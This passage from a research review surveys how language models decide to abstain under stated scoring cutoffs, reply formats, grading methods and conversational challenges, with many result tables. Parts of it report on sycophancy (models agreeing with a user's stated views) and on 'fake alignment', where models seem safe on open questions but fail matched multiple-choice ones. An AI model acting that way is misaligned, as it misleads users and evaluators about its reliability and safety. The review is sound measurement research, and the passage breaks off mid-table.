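Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *AbstentionBench* that training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. But even their "answer unknown" category consists of questions that have no agreed answer, rather than questions whose answers a particular model lacks.

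### A changed answer as a sign of uncertainty

A tester can also use an "I don't know" option without relying on the model to choose it. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask each four-option question twice, adding "I don't know" the second time. If the model picks the same answer both times, they keep it. If the model switches to any other option, including "I don't know", they count the question as an abstention.

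The tests covered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The method cut wrong answers from 40.25% to 20.12% of all questions, but it also withheld correct answers to about 9% of them. Together, these failures affected 29.44% of questions, down 10.81 points from the original 40.25%. Offering "I don't know" as an option and accepting the model's choice reduced failures by only 2.25 points.

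The models almost never chose "I don't know". Qwen3-4B, for example, first got 39 questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With the option added, it switched to "I don't know" on two of them and to a different answer on 21. It also changed seven of its 61 correct answers. The method therefore detects unstable answers but provides little evidence about whether a model will admit ignorance.

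It is also unclear whether adding "I don't know" helps for any reason other than changing the prompt. The researchers inserted it at a random position, which can change the letters of the other options, and they didn't compare this with reshuffling the original four. The benefit was largest where accuracy was low. The failure total for Llama 3.1 8B fell by 26 points on a graduate-level benchmark where it had answered 32% correctly, while Qwen3-4B gained nothing on common-sense questions, where it was already right 86% of the time. None of the models reasoned in writing before answering. Doing so might have made their answers more accurate and left fewer errors for the method to correct.

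## Instructions to abstain in short-answer questions

A short-answer question has no list of options where a tester could add "Unknown", so the tester has to tell the model in the prompt that it may decline. The tester can also specify how sure the model should be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose doing this by stating the test's scoring rule next to the question.

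Most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, so it ranked below o4-mini, which declined 2.6% and got 20.6% right. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. About 9% of the extra answers it gave were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by default, so it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer.

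### The break-even point

Under the proposed rule, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, the stated cutoff. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining always earns the cutoff, t, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than t. If it has a 60% chance of being right about Oasis and the cutoff is 0.75, it would earn 0.60 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining.

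A tester can create the same incentive with a penalty. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then answering with probability p of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p)L is above zero, which means when p is above L / (1 + L). Cutoffs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), stated the penalty in the prompt. The later version rewards abstention instead, because that incentive is easier to understand.

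### Four leading models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA with the rule in the prompt. The scores below use the penalty version, in which a model that always abstains scores 0.

| Model | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
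| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the cutoff rose. But they didn't abstain enough, and at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by never answering. The scores at 0.9 look extreme partly because each error subtracts nine points. In the reward version, Claude Opus 4.5 earned 0.80 at that cutoff, while always abstaining would have earned 0.90.

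These scores don't show why the models answered too often. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have taken too little notice of the cutoff. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, which improved all four models' scores at every cutoff. The repeated answers therefore contained information about reliability that the models had not fully used when deciding whether to answer.

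### Reply format and stated cutoff

A prompt of this kind makes abstention an acceptable reply and also sets a cutoff. Moon (2026) varied the two separately in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The November 2026 study covers 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), one from each of three stages of training for four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure.

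Each checkpoint answered every question with no scoring rule and with cutoffs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Moon gave each prompt with and without the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the abstention rates, with two models outside the main 12 in the last rows.

| Model | Without the line: no rule / 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | With the line: no rule / 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 |
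| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4 / 24 / 20 / 19% | 54 / 93 / 91 / 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 12 / 80 / 70 / 68% | 58 / 97 / 97 / 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 2 / 8 / 4 / 3% | 23 / 82 / 76 / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 / 19 / 17 / 19% | 42 / 63 / 66 / 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 / 17 / 16 / 14% | 18 / 38 / 40 / 41% |

At a cutoff of 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9, which demands more certainty, should also have raised abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

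Other changes of wording also had larger effects than the cutoff. Without the "I abstain" line, and with the cutoff still at 0.75, the model abstained 24% of the time when Moon expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time in two paraphrases. Abstention was 9% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. It was 55% when the prompt dropped the cutoff and told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. The "I abstain" line both names a way to decline and restricts the form of the reply, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. But asking for brevity alone lowered abstention, so the line's effect probably comes from naming a way to decline.

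Abstention was already at 93% at the lowest cutoff, so it had little room to rise. This can't be the whole explanation, because four other models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, yet raising the cutoff added at most 3.4 points.

A model that abstains on nearly everything may still be following the rule. The released OLMo 3 model declined 483 of the 500 questions at every cutoff. When told never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right, so a model that gave each answer less than an even chance would have been right to decline them all. The checkpoints also chose well which few questions to answer, getting 81–84% of them right, compared with 47% of all questions when they had to answer. In factor-model terms, the line shifted the threshold for abstaining a lot, but the decisions still depended on what the models knew.

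### Decisions that no fixed belief allows

Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance of being right about Oasis. It should answer at cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Whatever its estimate, if it abstains at one cutoff, it should abstain at every higher one. Decisions that follow this rule are monotone. Five cutoffs allow 32 patterns of answering and abstaining, and only six are monotone. A tester can run this check without knowing the model's estimate or the correct answer.

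Without the "I abstain" line, an average of 13.5% of questions failed the check, ranging from 1.4% in one checkpoint to 40.1% in the released OLMo 3 model. If that model had abstained at random 70% of the time, about 71% of questions would have failed, so its decisions were more consistent than random ones but still often inconsistent. With the line, only 0.2–7.6% failed. However, Moon used three cutoffs in that test instead of five, and a model that abstains on almost everything passes almost automatically.

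A model might fail even if it applied the rule. A "90%" in the prompt might change its estimate of its own chances, and small disturbances can change a close decision. In a separate test, Moon sampled five replies from OLMo 3 to each of 100 questions at a single cutoff, and all five decisions agreed on only 45 questions, so some inconsistency across cutoffs is probably noise.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

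A model might fail to follow a cutoff because it has no usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer to each of 50 questions, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked the model to either give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 0.8, the model should give the answer at a cutoff of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

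Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the correct decision in some cases (60% to 85%) but not in others (20%, 40% and 95%). The score is the drop in the model's probability of giving the answer in the first group, minus the drop in the second. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the cutoff scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

This score penalizes gradual shifts between abstaining and answering. A model that shifts gradually could score only 0.22 even if its switching points, the stated probabilities at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, were in the right places. But the switching points were also wrong. In the released OLMo 3 model, the switching point rose from 55% under the lowest cutoff to 68% under the highest, an increase of 13 points when the rule requires 40. In Tulu 3, it moved in the wrong direction.

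Removing the question and answer raised the average score to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints then scored 0.30 to 0.51. When Tulu 3 could see its own answer, it weighed its own judgement of that answer about as heavily as the number in the prompt, so the supplied number didn't fully replace its estimate. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better with the answer in view, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, yet a higher cutoff barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions, so being able to apply the rule to a supplied number didn't mean they applied it to their own uncertainty.

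### How graders code abstentions

All these rates depend on which replies count as abstentions, and Moon used two methods to decide this. The main grader was a language model that judged each reply correct, wrong or not an attempt to answer. The other method was a fixed rule that counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain". The table gives the abstention rates from each method at a cutoff of 0.75, without the "I abstain" line.

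| Model | Language-model grader | First-sentence rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 70% | 62% |
| SmolLM3 3B, released version | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 5% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero General | 20% | 1% |

The last model, RL-Zero General, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. It never marks where its reasoning ends, so the grader had to judge the whole transcript. The grader could count a long discussion that reaches no answer as an abstention, while the rule could count it as a wrong answer, but Moon didn't resolve the difference.

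A gap like this can look like a failure of measurement invariance even when the model abstains equally often in both formats. Suppose a model leaves 20 of 100 questions unanswered in each format. In one, it always says "I don't know" in the first sentence. In the other, it discusses the question without committing to an answer, and it says "not sure" in the first sentence only once. A grader that judges the content of the whole response finds 20% abstention in both formats. The first-sentence rule finds 20% and 1%, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the format had greatly shifted the threshold for abstaining.

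The risk applies here because the coding problem depended on the format. With the "I abstain" line, the two methods disagreed on only about 0.4% of replies, since the line gives models a standard way to decline. Without it, the main grader counted 7.7% of replies as abstentions even though their first sentence did not declare one. Nearly all abstentions by SmolLM3, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 were of this kind.

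The method of coding abstentions can also change how models rank, which could be mistaken for a change in loading. According to the grader, one SmolLM3 checkpoint abstained 12% of the time and one OLMo 2 checkpoint 3%. Under the rule, the rates were 0.2% for the SmolLM3 checkpoint and 0.5% for the OLMo 2 checkpoint.

Moon compared both methods with hand-checked labels. On 240 random replies, the grader agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time and the rule 83.8%. On 60 replies where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 86.7% and 10.0%. The grader is better at identifying replies that contain no answer, but some of those replies are not self-reports of ignorance. In the released OLMo 3 model, for example, about a quarter of the undeclared abstentions were replies that hit the length limit.

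The effect of the "I abstain" line is far too large to be explained by how responses were coded, but a weaker result reversed with the coding method. Under the grader, models were about six percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the cutoff than when it was below, but under the first-sentence rule they were about three points less likely.

### Applying the cutoff outside the model

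A developer can have the model always answer, then show the answer only if a separate estimate of whether it is correct exceeds the cutoff. This avoids relying on the model's decision about whether to abstain. Moon did this with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. Raw P(True) was too unreliable to use, and at a cutoff of 0.75 it did worse than always abstaining. Moon therefore recalibrated it using questions with known answers. For example, if answers with a P(True) near 0.95 are right only 60% of the time, recalibration replaces 0.95 with 0.60.

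The table compares this external cutoff with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line. The gain is the average reward minus the reward for always abstaining. It roughly equals the share of questions answered times the difference between accuracy and the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Share answered: line / external | Accuracy when answering: line / external | Gain: line / external |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
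| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | +0.025 / +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | +0.008 / +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / +0.001 |

The external cutoff is monotone by design. Its advantage was clear at 0.5 but within the margin of error at 0.75, and at 0.9 both gains were close to zero. When Moon made both methods answer the same number of questions, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. The gain at 0.5 therefore seems to come mainly from answering more questions.

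These results also depended on having known answers from the same question sets. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA at a cutoff of 0.75, it let through 29% of answers and scored 0.066 below always abstaining, which implies that only about half of those answers were right. Recalibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA was too strict at 0.75 but still scored well above always abstaining at 0.5. Moving between the sets changed the accuracy that a given value of P(True) corresponded to, but not how P(True) ranked the questions within a set.

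### Training a model to follow a cutoff

Moon next trained the released OLMo 3 model on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, with stated cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.9. The target response was an answer when recalibrated P(True) was above the cutoff and "I don't know" otherwise. At a cutoff of 0.5, the trained model answered 31% of new questions. It should have answered more at 0.3, a cutoff not used in training, but it answered only 17%.

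Training on four cutoffs worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a cutoff of 0.3, 54% at 0.4, 27% at 0.5, 19% at 0.6 and 5% at 0.75, and only 0.1% of questions failed the monotonicity check. The model still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at new cutoffs didn't match the training rule closely enough. The result comes from a single training run that used 50% more examples, so the extra training may have helped as well as the extra cutoffs.

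The improvement did not hold when the wording changed. When the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered 93% of questions at a cutoff of 0.75. When Moon replaced the cutoffs with equivalent point penalties, the model answered 39% at a penalty of 1, 40% at 3 and 43% at 4. A model can therefore make almost perfectly consistent decisions in one format and lose that consistency when the same rule is worded differently.

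Training may still work despite these failures. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on two cutoffs scored higher than it would have by always abstaining when tested at 0.75, a cutoff not used in training. The original model had not. Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to state better confidence figures, but two of the three resulting models stated 29% confidence for almost every answer.

### Other models and other payoffs

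The models Moon tested have 3 to 32 billion parameters, many of them are closely related, and all the questions are short and factual. Stronger models may respond more to a stated cutoff. On a smaller set of SimpleQA questions, none of the four released models in the main study abstained detectably more at a cutoff of 0.9 than at 0.75, while the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally did. But they didn't vary the reply format, so we can't tell from their results whether one added line would affect abstention more than the cutoff does in those models.

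*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer commercial models and the older Llama 3 8B on PopQA. By default, all three answered nearly every question. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of them, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%. Because the instruction's effect varied so much between models, a tester couldn't correct for it by adding the same amount to every model's score.

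Their own prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining when p is above 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating and listed principles such as truthfulness and humility. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess, which showed what the model had withheld.

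| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | Payoffs, confidence and principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained when its answer or best guess was wrong | 88% | 64% |
| Abstained when its answer or best guess was right | 53% | 19% |
| d′ calculated from these rates | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The two prompts produced very different abstention rates, but abstention distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well with both. Changing the prompt therefore mostly shifted the threshold for abstaining, as the "I abstain" line also seems to have done.

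Zong and colleagues report that the announced reward for abstaining was the most powerful part of their prompt, and Moon notes that it had far more effect than the penalty for errors. A model that maximised its expected score would behave the same way if their payoffs were replaced by a penalty of 2.33 and no reward for abstaining, because the break-even point would still be 70%. Moon suggests that models respond mainly to whether abstaining earns anything, and much less to how much.

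## The same items as multiple choice and as open questions

Removing the answer options changes a question more than rewording the prompt does, because the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Researchers measure this effect by giving models the same items in both forms. Most of these studies measure knowledge, social bias or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) rather than reports of ignorance.

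In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that a model's safety score can depend on the question format. They wrote open questions on topics such as fairness and privacy, then made a multiple-choice version of each with safe and harmful options. The 14 models they tested passed, on average, 95% of the open questions but only 51% of the multiple-choice ones. On ordinary science questions the averages were much closer (82% and 76%), so the models could handle multiple choice in general. Wang and colleagues concluded that many models had memorised a style of safe answer without understanding what makes an answer safe.

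But the scoring also differed between the two formats. GPT-4 judged the open answers, while a model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose correctly in every order of the options. A model that always picked the first option would fail every question, regardless of what it had learned about safety.

### A scaffold that dropped the answer options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) set out to test whether safety scores hold when a model works inside a scaffold, which is software that manages several calls to the model. The main study scored 60,112 replies from six models. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a task into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and combine the results in a final call. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe or correct replies from 75.9% to 68.6%.

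Gringras then checked the prompts sent in each call and found the answer options in 75 of the 150 that asked the model to split a task, but in only eight of the 423 that contained the sub-questions. The model therefore answered most sub-questions without seeing the options, although the final call included them again. When Gringras added the options to every sub-question for 200 items, four of five models recovered 40–91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. This suggested that some of the apparent loss of safety came from the format, so Gringras tested format in a separate experiment.

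### Scores on matched items

Five models each answered 220 items in both formats. They answered each version twice, once in a single call and once in a four-call procedure that always showed the full question, which produced 4,400 replies. The two procedures gave nearly identical totals, so the figures below combine them.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
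| Sycophancy (opinion questions from a user with stated views) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Higher scores are better throughout, so the models looked less sycophantic and less biased without answer options, but also less knowledgeable. Gringras suggests that listing the agreeable answer among the options may make a model more likely to choose it, though the experiment didn't test this.

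BBQ comes closest to measuring reports of ignorance, because on 32 of its 60 items the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. The published figures imply that scores on these items rose only from 97.2% to 99.1% when the answer options were removed. On the other 28 items, where the passage contains the answer, they rose from 91.1% to 99.3%. Most of the overall gain therefore came from questions the models could answer from the passage.

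These gaps could come from the scoring as well as the format. A program extracted the chosen letter from each multiple-choice reply, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open answers using separate instructions for each benchmark. A judge that accepted vague answers to the sycophancy questions would raise the open scores even if the models were equally sycophantic in both formats.

The last two benchmarks in the table serve as controls. A generally lenient judge should have raised open scores on them too, but the MMLU score fell and the factual recall score hardly moved. This counts against general leniency, but the judge could still be lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU. The factual recall result is also very imprecise, since with only ten items the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points.

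Another problem with the MMLU comparison is that three of its questions referred to options that the open version didn't show. Without those questions, the gap in the single-call condition fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

Gringras also had Claude Opus 4.6 audit 30 open BBQ answers, which found no lenient judgements. In another check, GPT-5.2 agreed with 90% of the original scores on a sample of replies, but those replies came from the main study. Neither check covers the open sycophancy answers, where the gap was largest. People could regrade those answers without knowing which model wrote them. A tester could also remove the option letters from the multiple-choice replies and have the same judge grade both sets.

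### Keyword classifiers of refusal

Gringras had a more serious problem scoring refusals in the main study. An earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical phrases, and a later version replaced it with a language-model judge. Across 11,622 responses, the two methods had a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

| Finding | Keyword classifier | Language-model judge |
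| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Rate of information leaks in sub-calls | 39.3% | 4.4% |

Only the first finding held up well. The fifth, about differences in how models organise their refusals, held up only in a modified form. Gringras concludes that the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five. The judge can make mistakes too, but it agreed with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 94.7% of a sample of these responses.

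Keyword classifiers tend to miss indirect refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), people identified 94 refusals among 200 responses from 32 models. A standard list of 31 phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", caught only 53 of them and wrongly flagged about four other responses. Using the list alone would give a refusal rate of about 28%, when the true rate was 47%. Phrase matching worked better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses to a set of safe and unsafe prompts, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier.

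If one format prompts more indirect refusals than another, a keyword classifier will produce a false difference in refusal rates between them. Moon's first-sentence rule could do the same for abstention rates.

### Whether models keep their order

The average rise of 19.6 points on the sycophancy questions could mean either that the open format moved a threshold shared by all the models or that it made the scores depend on something else. Gringras's results for each model help tell these explanations apart.

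| Model | Multiple choice | Open | Change in points | Change on the normal curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 | 0.49 |

The last column shows the difference between the two percentages after converting each to a position on the normal curve, as in the calculation of d′. These differences range from 0.07 to 0.87, so no single correction would convert multiple-choice scores into open-question scores. A shift in a shared threshold would have given every model roughly the same difference, even though the changes in percentage points would have varied.

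The gap between the highest and lowest scores is similar in both formats, at 42 and 46 points. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.71, but with only five models the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.98. Five models are also far too few to estimate loadings, so the study can't test metric invariance.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 swap first and second place between the two formats, but this may depend on the 70 questions in the experiment. The main study used 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%, the same order as in the open format. Gringras also built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, a possible conflict of interest that could have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect.

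On BBQ, the models differed little in the open format. Out of 120 replies per format, the number of errors ranged from four (DeepSeek) to 12 (GPT-5.2) in multiple choice and from zero to three in the open format. GPT-5.2 moved from last place to a tie for third, but one or two more errors would have changed the order again. Wang and colleagues' safety scores also varied less in the open format, from 85% to 100%, compared with 11% to 96% in multiple choice. A narrow range could mean that open answers depend less on the trait, or that the open questions are too easy to separate the models.

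Other studies differ on whether models keep their ranking when the format changes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small models on modified BBQ questions, and Mistral 7B was the most biased with closed options and the least biased in open answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions about the news, with and without options, and their ranking stayed the same. Without options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, with drops ranging from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. Models can therefore lose different amounts of accuracy and still keep their order, especially when their scores are far apart to begin with.

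Self-descriptions may be less stable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared direct questions about a trait with scenarios meant to measure the same trait. Across models, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of −0.07. However, the items differed in content as well as format, so this is not a matched comparison.

### What the options give away

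In tests of knowledge, answer options can contain clues unrelated to the subject. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. On a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, it reached 83%. In one chemistry question, nine options were numbers followed by the unit J/K, while the correct option was "0" with no unit.

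These results show that the clues exist, but not that models rely on them when they can also see the question. If models do, their multiple-choice scores should go up, which could explain part of the gap that Gringras found on MMLU, but not the one on TruthfulQA, where the multiple-choice scores were lower.

Chandak and colleagues propose an alternative called answer matching. A model answers the question without options, and a second model checks whether its answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. To test the method, they used difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and compared each scoring method with the program by calculating Scott's π:

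π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of questions on which the method and the program agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
| --- | --- |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grading open answers without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching open answers to a reference | 0.97 |
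| DeepSeek V3 matching open answers to a reference | 0.98 |

The second method shows that similar averages can be misleading. When the model had to judge each option separately, it got about 50% of the questions right, close to the 52% from answer matching. With both rates near 50%, Pₑ is about 0.5, so a π of 0.43 means that this method agreed with the program on about 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 71.5% of the questions and disagreed on the other 28.5%.

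For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, two of the researchers graded open answers by hand. The best matching models agreed with the two graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. When the researchers ranked 17 models using answer matching, several models' ranks changed by more than chance would explain. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while some commercial models rose. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20% across the models.

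By contrast, Goecke and colleagues found that people's knowledge scores in the two formats correlated perfectly after correction for measurement error. Chandak and colleagues suggest that some commercial models rise in the rankings because developers have optimised them for conversation. People don't differ in this way, which may be why format affects their ranking less. However, Chandak and colleagues didn't correct their scores for measurement error before comparing rankings, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

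Answer matching also requires questions that make sense without their options and have only one right answer. Selecting such questions left 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond and removed many MMLU-Pro questions on law, psychology and history. The researchers didn't test whether a model could be marked correct by giving several answers at once. The matcher marks every reply as a match or not, so it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

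*LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five commercial models' understanding of long recordings with matched questions in both formats. Multiple-choice results only weakly predicted the quality of open answers. For a randomly chosen pair of items, one answered correctly in multiple choice and one incorrectly, the open answer to the first was better only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Excluding partly correct open answers, the models were right only in multiple choice in 19% of cases and only in the open format in 6%. On one item, all five models answered the open question correctly, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when it was among the options.

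### Training on several formats

A model's answers may depend on the format because its training didn't include enough variety. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, tested this by rewriting 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They wrote three versions of each question in each format and counted the question as solved in that format if the model got at least two right.

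They then trained copies of GLM4-9B, an open model, on different mixtures of formats and tested them on new questions. They used the same number of training examples for the two middle columns below and about twice as many for the last.

| Measure | Before training | Multiple choice only | 30% of items in all four formats | All items in all four formats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved as multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
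| Solved as an open question | 26.6% | 26.6% | 30.7% | 34.2% |
| Solved in at least one format | 76.7% | 81.6% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Solved in all four formats | 12.1% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple choice alone raised multiple-choice scores by 5.5 points but didn't increase the share of questions solved in all four formats. With Llama 3.1 8B, that share also barely changed, rising from 6.7% to 6.8%, compared with 13.4% after training on all four formats. A developer could therefore improve a model's multiple-choice score without making its knowledge easier to use in other formats.

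Liu and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the last row by the one above it, which gives 16% for the untrained model. This probably understates the model's consistency. Random guessing would solve about half of the true/false questions under the two-out-of-three rule, so many questions count as solved in one format by luck. The share solved in all four formats also can't exceed the 24.8% solved in fill-in-the-blank, the hardest format. The model reached about half of that maximum. If success in each format were independent of the others, it would solve only 2% of questions in all four.

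Consistency as a share of the maximum rose from 49% before training to 53% after multiple-choice training and 60% after training on all items in all formats. Part of the gain in the last row therefore came from higher scores in the harder formats. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the rewriting, since human raters judged that about 8% of the rewritten questions they checked no longer had the original answer.

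Model size mattered more than this training. The larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats without the training, more than the 9B model solved with it. Training on all formats raised the larger model's share to 31.1%. The training helped much less on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, where it raised the 9B model's accuracy on open questions only from 23.4% to 24.6%. Multiple-choice training lowered that accuracy to 22.3%.

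## Follow-up questions in conversation

A conversation differs from a single question in ways that could affect a report of ignorance. The model's earlier answers are part of its input when it replies again, and the user can challenge them. Information may also arrive in pieces, so the model has to reply before it has everything it needs. The user may also seem to be a particular kind of person, such as a patient or a doctor.

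Early tests mostly examined whether models change their answers under pressure. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that asking only "Are you sure?" made models change an average of 46% of their classifications across ten models and seven tasks. But such studies mostly counted how often models abandoned correct answers, and a model may also use the second turn to fix a mistake. Two newer papers that count both have conflicting results. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without new information led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that such challenges are useful feedback if the model is allowed to reason before it answers.

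### Advice that agrees or disagrees

Before the abstention experiment with GPT-4o and Gemma described earlier, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to advice in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. A second prompt then presented advice from an invented language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The researchers made this adviser agree with Gemma's first answer, disagree with it or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

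| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% follows from the published averages. It measures noise, because Gemma had no new information and could not see its first answer. Showing that answer removed the noise, so a model that repeats itself in a conversation may look more certain than it is. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model.

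Some changes of mind are reasonable. If the model's confidence in its answer is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, the chance that the first answer is right becomes

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer to a two-option question and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, the probability that the answer is correct falls to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, so the model should keep it. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched much more often when its first answer was hidden.

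| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed to keep the answer, in theory | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
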